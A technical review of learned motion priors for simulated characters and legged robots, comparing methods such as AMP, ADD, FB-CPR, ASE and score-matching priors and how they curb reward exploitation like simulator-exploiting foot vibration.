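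| Reference motion | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Run | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Vault over boxes | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| 47 minutes of dance | 0.299 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 91 minutes of varied motion | 0.438 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

AMP's large errors are unsurprising, since it does not have to keep time with the clip. The results for DeepMimic and ADD are closer. On the vault, the DeepMimic policies tripped and then ran in place, while ADD cleared the boxes. On the run, ADD had trouble keeping the body in the right place. It also failed at some acrobatics. The character learned to stand on the ground instead of doing a sideflip, and to lie down and get up again instead of rolling.

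Copying a motion closely did not necessarily reduce task performance. When the character had to follow steering commands while imitating a walk, ADD had a position error of 0.024 metres and a speed error of 0.27 metres per second, compared with 0.117 metres and 0.37 metres per second for AMP. However, a walking clip suits a steering task. ADD also needs a target pose at every moment, so it lacks the freedom that let AMP's character combine walking and punching.

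ADD also improved a gait without any recordings. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference pose with 12 target values for a simulated four-legged robot, including commanded speed, body height and the time each foot spends in the air. A robot trained with a manually tuned reward shuffled and jittered. The robot trained with ADD lifted its feet higher and took longer strides, though it followed speed commands slightly less well. Some unnatural movement therefore comes from badly balanced objectives, and balancing them better can reduce it without a naturalness prior.

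### One policy for many tasks

The AMP study trained a new policy and a new discriminator for every task. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained one humanoid policy on about 29 hours of motion capture and then gave it tasks it had not trained on. Their method, FB-CPR, learns a whole family of behaviours, each labelled by a list of 256 numbers, $z$. One network, $B$, turns a state into such a list. Another, $F$, summarizes which states the behaviour labelled $z$ will go on to visit. For a new reward $r$, the program computes

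$$z = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big], \qquad Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

where $Q_r$ is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then runs the behaviour with that label. Working out the label and running a 300-step attempt takes about 12 seconds in all, with no further training.

A discriminator keeps these behaviours close to the recordings. It receives a state and a label, so it can check whether the character is moving like the recordings with that label. The reward it gives is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. With an ideal discriminator, the average reward is minus the KL divergence between the policy's behaviour and the recordings. Unlike AMP's style reward, this reward has no lower limit, so in theory the penalty for a state that never occurs in the recordings can be arbitrarily large.

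Tirinzoni and colleagues compared FB-CPR with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 45 tasks defined by a reward and 50 defined by a target pose. They trained TD3 from scratch for each task, without motion data. On the reward tasks, FB-CPR earned 61% of TD3's reward on average. The researchers then showed 50 people pairs of videos, without saying which method had produced which, and asked them whether each character had done the task and which one moved more like a human.

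| Tasks | TD3 succeeded | FB-CPR succeeded | TD3 more human-like | FB-CPR more human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 reward tasks | 49.8% | 63.2% | 4.2% | 83.5% |
| 50 target poses | 87.2% | 54.0% | 6.0% | 69.1% |
| Walking with arms raised | 26.0% | 58.0% | 0.4% | 97.8% |

The first row is the most direct evidence that a prior can reduce specification gaming. TD3 earned more reward, but the raters less often thought it had done what the task described. The gap was wider still in the last row, which covers nine further tasks that combined walking with various arm positions. The result was reversed for the target poses. A pose describes what the designer wants fairly completely, so the optimizer has less room to game it, and the pull towards recorded behaviour mostly hindered the character.

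However, the two methods differ in more than the prior, since TD3 trained separately on each task and FB-CPR trained on none of them. Removing the motion data from FB-CPR does not isolate the prior's effect either, because without the data the character could not stay standing, and its average reward fell from 152 to 24. As in *DeepMimic*, the recordings made the policy's actions look natural and also helped it learn to act at all.

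*Task Tokens* (2025) describes a smaller, preliminary study in which about 100 people judged which motions looked more human. The paper's new method learned its tasks faster and performed better than PULSE, an older method, but people found PULSE's motion more human. The researchers think this is probably because PULSE keeps the policy closer to its prior.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also wrote some deliberately vague rewards. One rewarded the character for moving faster than about 1.4 metres per second, in any direction and by any means. TD3 produced completely unnatural movement, whereas FB-CPR ran forwards, probably because most of the running in its recordings goes forwards. Two other rewards were for standing with the right foot above a threshold, which was low in one and high in the other. Raising the foot high would have satisfied both, but FB-CPR raised it only as far as each one required.

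This help with vague instructions is weaker for unusual movements. As a share of TD3's reward, FB-CPR earned:

- 87% for ordinary locomotion
- 71% for sitting, lying and similar positions on the ground
- 48% for crawling
- 38% for jumping
- 16% for a handstand

Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the method struggles with problems far from its motion-capture data. But the prior may not account for the whole shortfall, because enlarging the networks from 25 million to 288 million parameters improved results under the same kind of prior. The average on the reward tasks rose from 61% to 72%, and success at reaching target poses, measured automatically, rose from 48% to 66%. None of these studies had people rate the motion while increasingly strong optimizers trained against one prior, so they don't show how much of the gain in naturalness would survive much stronger optimization.

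## Experiments with physical robots

The characters in these experiments existed only in simulation. A simulator only approximates friction, impacts and motors, and an optimizer can find movements that work because of the errors. On a physical robot, such a movement fails and may damage the machine. Hardware is therefore a strong test for this kind of specification gaming, but a weaker one for shortcuts that real physics permits.

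### A robot dog trained with three rewards

The first clear test came from Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They used the A1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. The task was to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and they trained policies with three different rewards:

- the task reward alone
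- the task reward plus 13 hand-made style terms from earlier work, most of them penalties for faults such as large torques, sudden changes of action, collisions and hard footfalls
- the task reward plus an AMP style reward, learned from 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot

The researchers adapted the dog's recorded motion to the robot's proportions and gave style a weight of 0.65 and the task a weight of 0.35. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor, which simulated about 4.2 years of movement.

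To compare efficiency, they used the mechanical cost of transport,

$$\text{cost of transport} = \frac{\sum_j \max(0,\ \tau_j\,\dot\theta_j)}{W\,v},$$

where $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$, $\dot\theta_j$ is the speed of its motor, $W$ is the robot's weight and $v$ is its speed. It measures the work the motors put in per metre, relative to the robot's weight. These are the results in simulation:

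| Commanded speed (m/s) | Measured speed: task only | Hand-made terms | Learned prior | Cost of transport: task only | Hand-made terms | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The task-only policy followed the speed commands most closely, by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. This moved the robot forward because the simulator's physics was inaccurate. At 0.4 metres per second, it took 13 times as much work per metre as the gait learned with the prior.

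The learned prior made the robot slightly too slow at every speed, while the hand-made penalties it replaced made the robot slightly too fast. Averaged over the four speeds, the robot missed the commanded speed by 0.06 metres per second with either method, compared with about 0.02 with the task-only policy.

Most of the improvement in efficiency did not require a learned prior. At 0.4 metres per second, the hand-made terms achieved 96% of the prior's reduction in cost of transport. The prior's cost of transport was still about 30% lower than theirs at the slowest speed and 21% lower at the fastest. With the prior, the designers also did not have to choose and balance 13 terms.

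Escontrela and colleagues never ran the task-only policy on the robot because its movements were too violent. Given its torques and motor speeds, it would very likely have failed on hardware. The policy trained with the prior worked on the physical robot. It followed a route with sharp turns, and when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, it switched from a pace to a canter. It also tracked speeds at which nobody had recorded the dog.

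### A safer way to sit down

In *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot with wheels for feet to stand up on its hind legs, drive around on two wheels and sit down again. They trained the sitting-down movement with a task reward alone, and it worked well in simulation. On the real robot, however, the robot fell forward onto its outstretched front legs, and the impact pushed the torque in its knees past the safety limit, even though the reward included a small torque penalty.

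The researchers recorded the robot standing up, reversed the recording and used it as a motion prior, instead of adjusting the reward terms by hand. When the robot stands up, its front wheels leave the ground from rest, so in the reversed recording they touch down gently. With the new policy, the robot bent its hind legs to lower its body before tipping forward, which reduced the impact.

Some conflict remained between the prior and the task. Rewarding a level body as soon as the command to sit arrived made the robot rush its descent and abandon the recorded style, so the researchers switched off the task reward for a fixed time after the command.

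Their method, Multi-AMP, trains a separate discriminator for each style and tells the policy which style to use. A skill without recordings receives no style reward. Besides the sitting motion, the robot learned to drive on four legs from another controller's movements and to duck under a table from movements computed by trajectory optimization. A single policy eventually learned all three tasks about as well as specialized policies did. Vollenweider and colleagues point out that this approach requires less time to tune rewards but more to produce motion data, which usually doesn't exist for a specific task.

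### Why natural movement suits a real machine

Escontrela and colleagues attribute their robot's efficiency to the dog motion it imitates. Dogs have evolved to move economically, and the policy learns some of this from the recordings. Real animals also cannot exceed the strength of their muscles or exploit friction that doesn't exist, so the recordings contain no feet vibrating at high speed. The discriminator can therefore penalize such vibration without measuring energy or torque.

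If this explanation is right, penalizing energy directly should produce some of the same gaits. Fu, Kumar and colleagues had already tried this on an A1, without animal recordings, in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021). They rewarded the robot for moving straight at a target speed and staying upright, and penalized mechanical power. They trained on uneven ground, so they didn't need separate rewards for lifting the feet. The physical robot walked at a target speed of 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5, much as sheep and horses change gait with speed.

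In simulation, the walk took 65% less energy per metre than that of a conventional controller with a fixed stepping pattern, but the saving at the highest speed was only 3%. Foot slipping and abrupt changes of torque also decreased during training, although the reward didn't penalize them. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, obtained a similar result on Unitree's Go1. With a reward term for energy per distance, the robot learned a four-beat walk at low speeds and a trot at higher ones. Saving energy can thus produce natural-looking gaits without a model of what is natural.

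A prior can also protect a robot without using natural movement. The reversed recording in Multi-AMP did not show a real animal's movement, but it helped because it ended in a soft landing. A natural movement can still suit a robot badly. *StyleLoco* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of a limping person to train a humanoid, and the physical robot reproduced the limp. This was the intended style, but presumably a poor way for an undamaged robot to travel. Naturalness helps on hardware to the extent that the recorded behaviour respects limits the robot shares.

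Humanoid robots share only some of these limits with people. Choi and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with and without AMP and measured how much of the positive work in the main leg joints came from each joint. With AMP, the knee's share fell from 31% to 17%, close to the human range of 14% to 17%. The ankle's share rose from 5% to 11%, still far below the 40% to 50% seen in people. The robot's visible movement matched human movement much more closely than its use of energy did.

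Adversarial dynamics priors, the method of Lee and colleagues, address this more directly by scoring momentum, contact forces and the timing of footfalls instead of poses. In simulation, they pushed a humanoid hard enough to change its speed by 3 metres per second and counted how often it stayed up:

| Training | Stayed up |
|---|---|
| Task reward, no reference data | 5.5% |
| Direct reward for matching the dynamics | 14.1% |
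| AMP, scoring poses | 73.4% |
| Adversarial dynamics prior | 91.4% |

The second and fourth methods used the same physical quantities and reference data, so the difference in their results suggests that the discriminator mattered as well as the choice of features. However, the new prior was sensitive to its design. Success fell to 30.5% when the researchers removed the signal for which foot was on the ground, and to 33.6% when they doubled the length of movement that the discriminator received, both far below AMP's success rate.

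The 16.7% improvement in the strongest push the robot could withstand is also less precise than it appears, because Lee and colleagues increased the pushes in steps and the two methods were one step apart. They credit AMP with an 80% success rate at a push of 99 newton-seconds, but also report 73.4% for AMP at that strength. They pushed the physical robot by hand to show that it could recover, but did not measure success rates.

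AMP and the new method both learned from the same computed movements, which isolates the effect of the features, but AMP might have done better with good human recordings. The dynamics prior also doesn't enforce natural joint movement, so its advantage points to physical feasibility more than natural appearance as the cause.

An energy penalty is not a safe replacement for either kind of prior, because a policy can game it too. When Choi and colleagues penalized positive motor work without also rewarding steady progress, some policies moved forward on one leg and followed the speed command badly. Others used much more energy to walk. Fu and colleagues had a different problem. Their single policy for all speeds learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at speeds where that wasted energy. They had to train separate policies for different speeds and combine them.

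### The cost in speed and agility

Choi and colleagues also measured the downsides of using a prior. They compared AMP with a training method inspired by passive dynamic walkers, simple machines that can walk down a gentle slope without motors. Early in training, they tilted gravity by up to 5 degrees so that the robot walked as if downhill. They added temporary rewards for making progress and using little motor work, then removed both the tilt and these rewards for the last 44% of training. The motion prior came from 127 clips of human walking and had a weight of 0.1. They trained each combination three times and tested it on forward walking in simulation.

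| Training | Cost of transport | Speed error (m/s) | Attempts in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Downhill training | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07% |
| Motion prior | 0.498 | 0.256 | 15.95% |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.60% |

The prior alone reduced the cost of transport by 11.7% but more than doubled the speed error. Policies with the prior averaged between 0.86 and 1.00 metres per second, compared with about 1.23 without it. Choi and colleagues matched speeds before comparing costs, so slower walking does not explain the reduction. But they left out attempts in which the robot travelled less than half a metre, so the reported cost excludes many of the prior's worst failures. They attribute the larger speed errors and the higher stuck rate to slower acceleration. The stuck rate also varied widely between training runs.

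The savings carried over to the physical G1. For forward walking, the cost of transport was:

- 0.581 with ordinary training
- 0.555 with downhill training
- 0.521 with the motion prior
- 0.436 with both

With the prior, the robot stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally, whereas without it the robot walked with bent knees. This is modest evidence, since the researchers tested one policy of each kind and measured only two to six walks per policy and direction. They consider the difference between the first two figures to be within the variation between trials.

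StyleLoco found a similar trade-off in simulation. Of the four methods Ma and colleagues compared, the policy whose only prior came from human motion used the least energy but followed speed commands worst. Adding a second discriminator, trained on the movements of an agile controller that had learned from hand-made rewards, raised the score for following linear speed from 4.2 to 5.5 and increased energy use by about a quarter. The resulting policy ran outdoors at up to 3 metres per second on a physical Unitree H1 humanoid. In effect, the second discriminator widened the range of acceptable behaviour to include movements that the human recordings lacked.

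Another response is to use the prior only for some gaits. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of robot legs with 12 joints, using AMP for walking, climbing stairs and goose-stepping, but not for running and jumping. They argue that the discriminator would penalize the large, explosive movements that a fast run or high jump needs, because human recordings contain few of them. All five gaits worked on the physical robot, with estimated success rates between 83% and 97%.

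Their argument is plausible, and it fits the earlier result in which a simulated character given only recordings of walking never ran. But their tabulated results include no running or jumping policy trained with the prior. They compare training curves for goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, so the movement differs as well as the prior. They predict that a strong prior would "likely" turn running into something closer to a smooth, fast walk, but they did not measure this.

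Six months later, *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the motion prior on a faster robot, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall. It trained the robot with separate discriminators for standing, turning on the spot, walking and running. The robot ran 100 metres on an athletics track at an average of 7.14 metres per second, or about 14 seconds. A motion prior is therefore compatible with high speed, at least when it includes recordings of running and uses separate discriminators for running and walking. The experiment does not measure how much the prior slowed the robot, because the paper reports no results for the same robot without one. The paper notes that other two-legged robots have run faster than human athletes, but with flailing arms and rigid torsos.

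Separate discriminators mattered at low speed as well. When all four skills shared one discriminator, the robot stood almost still instead of turning on the spot, because standing resembled part of the recordings regardless of the command. Huang and colleagues also had to keep the style reward from falling below zero, because with negative rewards the policy learned to end its attempts early to avoid collecting more. AMP's original reward avoids this problem because its minimum is zero.

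### Penalties and randomization beside the prior

Escontrela and colleagues replaced all 13 hand-made style terms with the prior, but most later systems combine the prior with hand-made terms. Choi and colleagues kept 12 terms for things like balance, posture, effort, smoothness and joint limits, in addition to rewards for following the commanded speed and turn. Huang and colleagues kept penalties for energy use, sudden changes of action and exceeding joint or torque limits.

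One reason to keep hand-written penalties is that engineers can learn little about a particular robot's limits from recordings of another body. A person's knee may bend further than the robot's, and a dog's muscles can't be used to work out the torque at which a motor fails. Engineers know these limits and can specify them directly. Vollenweider and colleagues went further than a penalty by ending an attempt whenever a joint exceeded its motor's maximum speed, which taught the policy to stay safely below it.

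The prior is more useful for coordination that is hard to specify. *DAMP* removed the prior from its humanoid's training but kept the other rewards, including penalties for foot slipping, hard contacts, energy use and collisions. Over repeated simulations, the average difficulty of stairs the robot mastered fell from level 5.76 to 4.74, and on rough ground with obstacles it fell from 5.89 to 4.32. The movements of its left and right sides also tended to become uneven.

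They then tested the policies on a physical robot, with 20 trials for each type of terrain and level of difficulty. Without the prior, the robot still crossed much of the terrain reasonably well, but on the hardest ground it swayed, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles. This is direct evidence on hardware that a prior can correct faults that a long list of penalties misses. The prior mattered less, though, than the part of training that taught the network to estimate hidden conditions from noisy sensors. Removing that part reduced the stair level further, to 3.38.

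All of these systems also use domain randomization, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physics during training so that a gait that relies on one exact value stops working reliably. Escontrela and colleagues varied the friction from 0.35 to 1.65, changed the robot's mass by up to a kilogram and the strength of its motor response by up to 15%, and disturbed its velocity at random intervals. They probably trained the task-only policy under the same conditions, and if so, this variation was not enough to stop it from vibrating its feet.

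Randomization discourages simulator exploits by making them earn task reward less reliably, and a motion prior does so by withholding style reward even when they work. Humanoid researchers usually combine both with penalties, so a successful run on hardware does not show how much the prior contributed. The strongest evidence for using a prior instead of penalties still comes from the A1, a four-legged robot that is considerably easier to keep upright than a humanoid.

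## Priors that are trained once and then frozen

AMP trains a new discriminator alongside every policy, so a designer has to keep the recordings and repeat the training for each task. A frozen prior would avoid this because it is trained once and reused unchanged. It would also give the same movement the same reward throughout training. The risk is that a policy could learn movements that the prior wrongly rewards, and the prior would not be updated to correct this.

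### Reusing a finished discriminator

*ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which presents a system for learning reusable movement skills, states that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploit its quirks and move unnaturally. It cites the AMP paper for this, but the AMP paper reports no such experiment. That paper only suggests that a discriminator should in principle be reusable, and that training it on the output of policies with more varied tasks might help. Xue Bin Peng led both projects, so the claim may come from the team's unpublished tests.

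In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and a discriminator together with AMP, then froze the discriminator and used it to train new policies on the same task. In one set of tests, the character had to reach a location in one of 12 styles, such as shambling like a zombie or holding its arms out like an aeroplane. A separate classifier, not used in the reward, checked whether the motion showed the right style.

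| Test | Discriminator keeps training | Frozen discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Style accuracy, average of 12 styles | 96% | 21% |
| Task return, average of 12 styles | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Task return for reaching a location, running clips | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Position error when copying a walk (m) | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Position error when copying a cartwheel (m) | 0.043 | 0.419 |

In the style tests, the new policies often did the task and ignored the style. With the aeroplane style, the task return was 0.871, slightly better than with ordinary AMP, but the style accuracy was zero. Results also varied between runs. Accuracy for the chicken style averaged 31% with a spread of 53 percentage points, which is what three runs would give if one learned the style and the other two missed it completely. With the running clips, the frozen discriminator did worse than training on the task reward alone, which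 gave a return of 0.62.

Mu and colleagues found that the frozen discriminator became less accurate as each new policy trained, which indicates that the policy was exploiting its errors. They attribute the failure to movements unlike any that the discriminator had trained on. A finished AMP discriminator is especially vulnerable to this. When training succeeds, the policy's motion comes to match the recordings, and an ideal discriminator then gives all motion, recorded or generated, the same score. The finished discriminator's most recent negative examples show only the small faults of a nearly finished policy, because the replay buffer holds only fairly recent output and lost the flailing of the first rounds long ago. A new policy starts by flailing, and nothing in the discriminator's recent training has kept the score for that low.

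### A fixed repertoire of skills

*ASE*, which stands for adversarial skill embeddings, makes a frozen discriminator usable by limiting what the character can do. It divides control between two policies. The low-level policy receives the character's state and a code $z$, a list of numbers that stands for a skill, and outputs joint targets. During pre-training it has no task. Its reward is

$$r = -\log\big(1 - D(s,s')\big) + \beta \log q(z \mid s,s'),$$

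where $D$ is a discriminator like AMP's and $q$ is an extra network, the encoder, that estimates which code produced a movement. The first term rewards motion that resembles the recordings. The second rewards motion from which the encoder can recover the code, so different codes have to produce visibly different skills. Without it, the policy could satisfy the discriminator by doing much the same thing for every code.

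Peng and colleagues pre-trained the low-level policy on 187 clips, about half an hour of walking, running and fighting with a sword and shield. Pre-training took over 10 billion steps, or roughly ten years of simulated time, and ran for ten days on one graphics processor. They then trained a separate high-level policy for each new task, without needing any clips. The high-level policy picks a code six times a second, and the low-level policy turns the code into joint targets thirty times a second.

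An optimizer can also exploit the choice of codes, as happened with the latent-space models in the AMP study. *ASE* places all codes on the surface of a sphere and samples them evenly during pre-training, so the high-level policy cannot choose a code far from those the low-level policy was trained on.

The high-level policy can still choose a bad sequence of codes. When it switched abruptly between skills, the character jittered, even though each skill looked natural separately. Peng and colleagues therefore kept the discriminator from pre-training, froze it, and added its score to the high-level policy's reward:

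$$r = 0.9\, r_G - 0.1 \log\big(1 - D(s,s')\big).$$

The character then moved more smoothly and switched between skills more naturally. The researchers report that exploitation of the fixed discriminator was "largely eliminated", because the low-level policy sufficiently limits what the character can do.

The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They report no measurement of exploitation and did not train a policy against the same discriminator without the low-level policy. The small style weight may also have helped, although an error large enough to produce $D = 0.99$ would still have added 0.46 per step to the reward, about half the maximum task reward on most of their tasks. It may also have helped that this discriminator had seen more kinds of bad motion, because it trained against a policy that was attempting many skills and, in a tenth of its attempts, recovering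 from a random fall. Some unnatural motion remained, including sudden jerks and recoveries from falls with needlessly energetic spins and flips. The clips contained no examples of getting up.

The limits on movement also prevented some gaming of the task reward. Policies trained from scratch on the task alone scored higher than *ASE* on four of the five tasks, often by moving unnaturally. To reach a location or strike a target, they threw themselves forward with erratic, high-energy movements. The largest gap was in reaching a location, where their return was 0.67 and *ASE*'s was 0.45. The fifth task was to place the tip of the sword at a target point. *ASE* scored 0.75 on it and the policies trained from scratch scored 0.56, presumably because *ASE*'s ready-made skills made a good posture easier to find.

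A poor repertoire makes such a system much less capable. Without the encoder's term in the reward, the return fell from 0.75 to 0.33 for placing the sword and from 0.82 to 0.50 for striking a target. Even the full system suffered from mode collapse and did not reproduce everything in the recordings.

### Generating a motion to follow

A frozen model can also generate an example motion for the policy to copy, so no learned score is needed to judge the policy's own motion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose this design in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (2025) because they considered adversarial training unstable. They also objected that the policy can't learn from a discriminator's single score which part of a movement is wrong.

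They first fitted recordings of human movement to the robot's body by keeping the limbs pointing in the same directions, keeping the feet in contact with the ground at the right moments, and penalizing jerky joint movement. They then trained a generator on the result. Its decoder network predicts the next pose from the current pose and a short random code. Another network, trained afterwards, outputs the code so that the predicted motion follows the commanded speed. The generator uses each predicted pose to predict the next, so it can continue for as long as necessary.

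While the policy trains, the frozen generator supplies a target pose at every step. The policy takes this pose as input and is rewarded for matching its joint angles and the positions of key points on the body. It also receives the usual task reward and penalties for undesirable behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report more natural motion than with existing methods, both in simulation and on a physical robot.

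This is motion tracking with a generator in place of the clip library. The policy has less to exploit than it would with a discriminator, because the distance to a known pose is easy to measure accurately. Errors in the generator still matter, since the policy will copy an unnatural target as faithfully as a natural one. As in other motion tracking, the policy is also limited to the motions it is given, and a generator that responds only to speed commands cannot supply a punch or a dodge.

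### Scoring motion with a diffusion model

The *SMP* paper's own method, score-matching motion priors, keeps AMP's freedom but replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise to recorded motions and adjusts a network to predict that noise. It uses only the recordings and involves no policy.

To score the character, the program takes the last ten frames of its motion, $x$, and adds noise $\epsilon$ in the same way:

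$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $i$ is the noise level, from 1 to 50, and $\bar\alpha_i$ falls as $i$ rises, so that less of the original motion remains. The frozen network then produces a prediction of the noise, $\hat\epsilon_i$. For motion like the recordings, the prediction is close. For strange motion, the network tends to treat some of the strangeness as noise, which makes the prediction worse. The reward is

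$$r = \exp\Big(-\frac{w_s}{3}\sum_{i\in\{8,15,22\}}\lVert\hat\epsilon_i-\epsilon_i\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $w_s$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the errors grow. It lies between 0 and 1, like AMP's style reward.

The added noise addresses the weakness of a frozen discriminator. Recordings cover a tiny part of the movements a body can make, and a network's output is unreliable for the rest. Heavy noise blurs natural and unnatural motion together, so even a flailing character produces inputs similar to some from the model's training. But heavy noise also hides small faults. Mu and colleagues found that low noise levels were very sensitive to jitter but less reliable for unfamiliar motion, so they averaged the errors at three intermediate levels.

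When they replaced this averaging with one random noise level for each reward, the character often stood still or fell over backwards instead of doing a backflip. They also had to adjust the error at each level by its running average, so the scale of the reward still changes somewhat during training even though the network is frozen. Without this adjustment, the average position error over three acrobatic skills rose from 0.057 to 0.176 metres.

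The frozen diffusion model avoided the failures of the frozen discriminator. Its style accuracy averaged 96% over the 12 styles, the same as AMP's, and a single model covered all of them, whereas AMP needed a new discriminator for each. Its average error when copying single clips was 0.046 metres, also the same as AMP's. Neither measurement was part of the reward, so a policy that had merely fooled the diffusion model would probably have done badly on them. The two methods did differ on individual styles, with the diffusion model reaching 65% accuracy for skipping, compared with 99% for AMP, and 98% for walking with the hands between the legs, compared with 69% for AMP.

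The task returns were at least as good as AMP's. The character learned from clips of running for the first three tasks in this table, and from three seconds of walking, jogging and running for the last.

| Task | Task reward alone | AMP | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and facing in given directions | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a location | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Dodging a thrown ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
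| Moving at a target speed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

In the dodging task, the character had less than half a second to react, and it learned to jump aside although no recording showed this. But the comparison with AMP somewhat favours SMP, because Mu and colleagues left AMP's task and style weights at 0.5 but changed SMP's for some tasks, including to 0.6 and 1.2 for dodging. SMP usually needed fewer simulated steps than AMP. They think this may be partly because its reward is steadier. However, each SMP step required more computation, and one policy took 11.5 hours to train, compared with 6.2 for AMP.

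For a task in which the character carries a box, they also capped the motion prior's contribution at the current task reward or 0.3, whichever was higher, because imprecise recordings of hands and boxes could conflict with the task. The cap also prevents the character from earning much reward by moving naturally while ignoring the box.

Freezing has another drawback, which better scoring does not remove. AMP lowers the reward for a movement that the policy overuses, whereas a frozen score depends only on the movement itself. If steps score slightly higher than slides, the policy with the highest style score takes only steps, whatever the proportions in the recordings. Mu and colleagues report this kind of mode collapse, particularly with large collections of motion, though it also occurs with AMP.

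Noise-conditioned energy-based annealed rewards (NEAR), which Diwan and colleagues published in 2025, also learns from recordings with different amounts of noise. Its network assigns each movement a single number, called an energy, which is used as the reward. Policy training starts with the energy function learned from the noisiest data, which is still informative when movement is very poor, and switches to more precise functions as the policy improves.

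The style and imitation tests don't show how a frozen diffusion model would perform against a much stronger optimizer. The longest training run whose length Mu and colleagues give was 600 million steps, and they did not deliberately search for unnatural movements that score well.

### Natural motion at the wrong time

A prior can score motion accurately and still be unhelpful. AMP, for example, can reward a character for walking when it should be running. Mo and colleagues argue that SMP has the same fault, and that a prior treating all the recordings alike can push the policy towards their most common movements.

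Their method, context-aware motion priors, uses two networks to decide how much weight each recording should get. One summarizes the situation $c$, the other summarizes a motion $x$, and the similarity of the two summaries is the relevance $R(c,x)$. Each recording then receives the weight

$$w(c,x) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha R(c,x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\exp\big(\alpha R(c,x')\big)\big]},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how selective the weights are and the average in the denominator runs over all the recordings. Suppose half the recordings show turning, with a relevance of 1, and half show walking, with a relevance of 0. If $\alpha$ is 2, turning receives a weight of about 1.76 and walking about 0.24.

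The relevance networks learn partly from the policy's own successes: when a movement earns more reward than expected, training increases its relevance to that situation. An exploit that earned more than expected could therefore change what counts as natural. A second training objective limits this risk by favouring recorded motions over the policy's own. The weights also apply only to recordings, so although they can promote a rare recorded movement, they cannot add a new one to the reference data.

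The method improved task returns on all five tasks that Mo and colleagues tried, with either AMP or SMP as the base, though the gains were generally smaller with SMP. The SMP version keeps the diffusion model frozen and adds a small network that adjusts the model's predictions to the situation. This network has to train on the recordings during each new task, so the designer loses one of SMP's main attractions, the ability to discard the recordings.

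### Scoring behaviour and restricting it

AMP, SMP and NEAR score behaviour. The policy can make any movement that the body and the physics allow, and the prior affects only the reward the movement receives. *ASE* mainly restricts behaviour, because its high-level policy can make only movements that some sequence of codes will produce.

Restriction gives an optimizer fewer errors to exploit. In *ASE*, a policy that controlled the body directly would choose 31 numbers thirty times a second, and a fixed discriminator would have to judge every movement that could result. The high-level policy instead chooses one code six times a second, and most codes lead to motion like the discriminator's training data. Restriction also holds however large the task reward is. A scoring prior with a maximum reward of 1 is outweighed once an unnatural movement earns enough on the task, but no task reward can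 produce a movement that the low-level policy cannot make.

Restricting a policy to a fixed repertoire makes it less flexible. SMP's character could learn to jump away from a ball because it wasn't limited to the motions in its running clips. A fixed repertoire built from the same clips might not have contained a jump. *NaP-Control* (2026) criticizes PULSE and similar systems, which restrict the policy with a compressed model of recorded motion, for limiting the motion's expressiveness and coherence over time. It proposes using a pre-trained diffusion policy to provide a richer set of actions. Earlier systems steered such policies by repeated optimization while the character was moving, which made control slow and sometimes unstable.

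Restrictions can also fail to prevent unnatural motion when each permitted choice is natural but the combination is not, as with the jitter in *ASE*. Adding a score for the resulting motion is a sensible response, and *ASE* suggests that the score can be frozen if the restriction is tight enough.

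## Cases where bad motion earned a good style score

A policy trained against a discriminator can keep moving unnaturally for two reasons. The discriminator may score bad motion nearly as high as good motion, or the policy may be stuck because every small change to its behaviour earns less, even though the scores are right. Only the first is a fault in the prior itself. The two are hard to tell apart in a video, and the AMP paper does not report the style reward that its failed motions earned.

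The clearest cases come from AMP's single-clip tests, in which there was no task reward to outweigh the style reward.

### Features that leave out the fault

In one test, Peng and colleagues removed velocities from the discriminator's input, leaving only consecutive poses. A character that should have learned to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. Putting the velocities back reduced the problem.

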